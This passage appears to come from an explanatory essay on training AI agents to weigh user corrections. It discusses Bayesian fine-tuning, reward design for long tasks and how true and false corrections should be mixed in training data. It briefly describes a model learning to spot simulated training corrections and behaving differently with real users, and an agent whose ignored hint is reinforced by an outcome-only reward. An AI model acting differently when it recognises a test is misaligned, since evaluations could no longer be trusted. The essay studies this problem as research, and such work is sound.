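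A more direct approach is to train a model to imitate a program that calculates the correct update. The training target can then include the right amount of doubt, so the model doesn't learn to treat one weak clue as conclusive. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an earlier version of this idea from Qiu and colleagues, in which a model learns to recommend flights by copying a Bayesian assistant.

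Such a program needs a list of possible explanations, their priors, and the likelihood of each piece of evidence. A designer can specify these for a flight recommendation but usually not for a fault in an unfamiliar codebase. Correct updating also can't make up for a worthless prior, as in Zeng and Zhang's experiment.

### From short exchanges to long tasks

None of these studies shows that the gains carry over to an agent that has been working on a task for hours. Their exchanges lasted one to about five turns, mostly on questions with short answers that software could check. The payment agent's user only suggests where to look, without giving an answer the agent could accept or reject. Real corrections can also be partly right, for example when a user names the right file but the wrong fault.

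Long tasks make it harder to reward the right behaviour. Suppose an agent ignores a good hint at step 40, finds the fault by luck at step 60 and passes the final test. A reward for passing reinforces everything it did, including ignoring the hint. Rewards for individual steps could avoid this, but someone has to decide which steps were useful.

Some evidence suggests that training matters more than the software around the model, known as scaffolding. Ríos-García and colleagues, who want reasoning itself to become a training target, estimated what explained differences in scientific agents' success. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their analysis could explain, and the choice of scaffolding accounted for 1.5%. However, they compared only two ordinary kinds of scaffolding, and neither was designed to keep the agent considering rival hypotheses.

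The mix of true and false corrections in training also affects how much a model learns to trust its users. If 90 of the 100 corrections in the count were true, a model that always yields would score 90, while the model that accepts 80% of true and 20% of false corrections would still score 80. Training on an even mix could therefore make a model too suspicious of expert users and too trusting of careless ones. The right mix depends on who will use the model, so it may differ between a coding tool for professionals and a public chatbot.

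Another risk of simulated corrections is that the model learns to recognise them. A trivia question followed by a stock objection looks little like a message from a developer who is fixing a bug, so a model could learn to weigh claims carefully in the first setting and carry on as before in the second. Tests that reuse the training templates would not expose the problem.

Unlike the models in these studies, agents can often test a correction. An agent that ran a fair and decisive test each time would score close to 100 in the count, whatever the mix of good and bad corrections. Developers could train agents to do this by starting runs from a wrong hypothesis, giving a true hint in half of them and an equally specific false one in the other half, and applying a small penalty for every step.

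The best strategy under such a reward is usually to test the hint. Suppose the hint has a 40% chance of being right, a check takes two steps, and ignoring a true hint wastes 21 steps, the median that Zhao and colleagues found for coding agents stuck on a wrong cause. Checking then takes two steps and saves 8.4 on average. It saves more steps than it takes unless the hint's chance of being right is below about one in ten.
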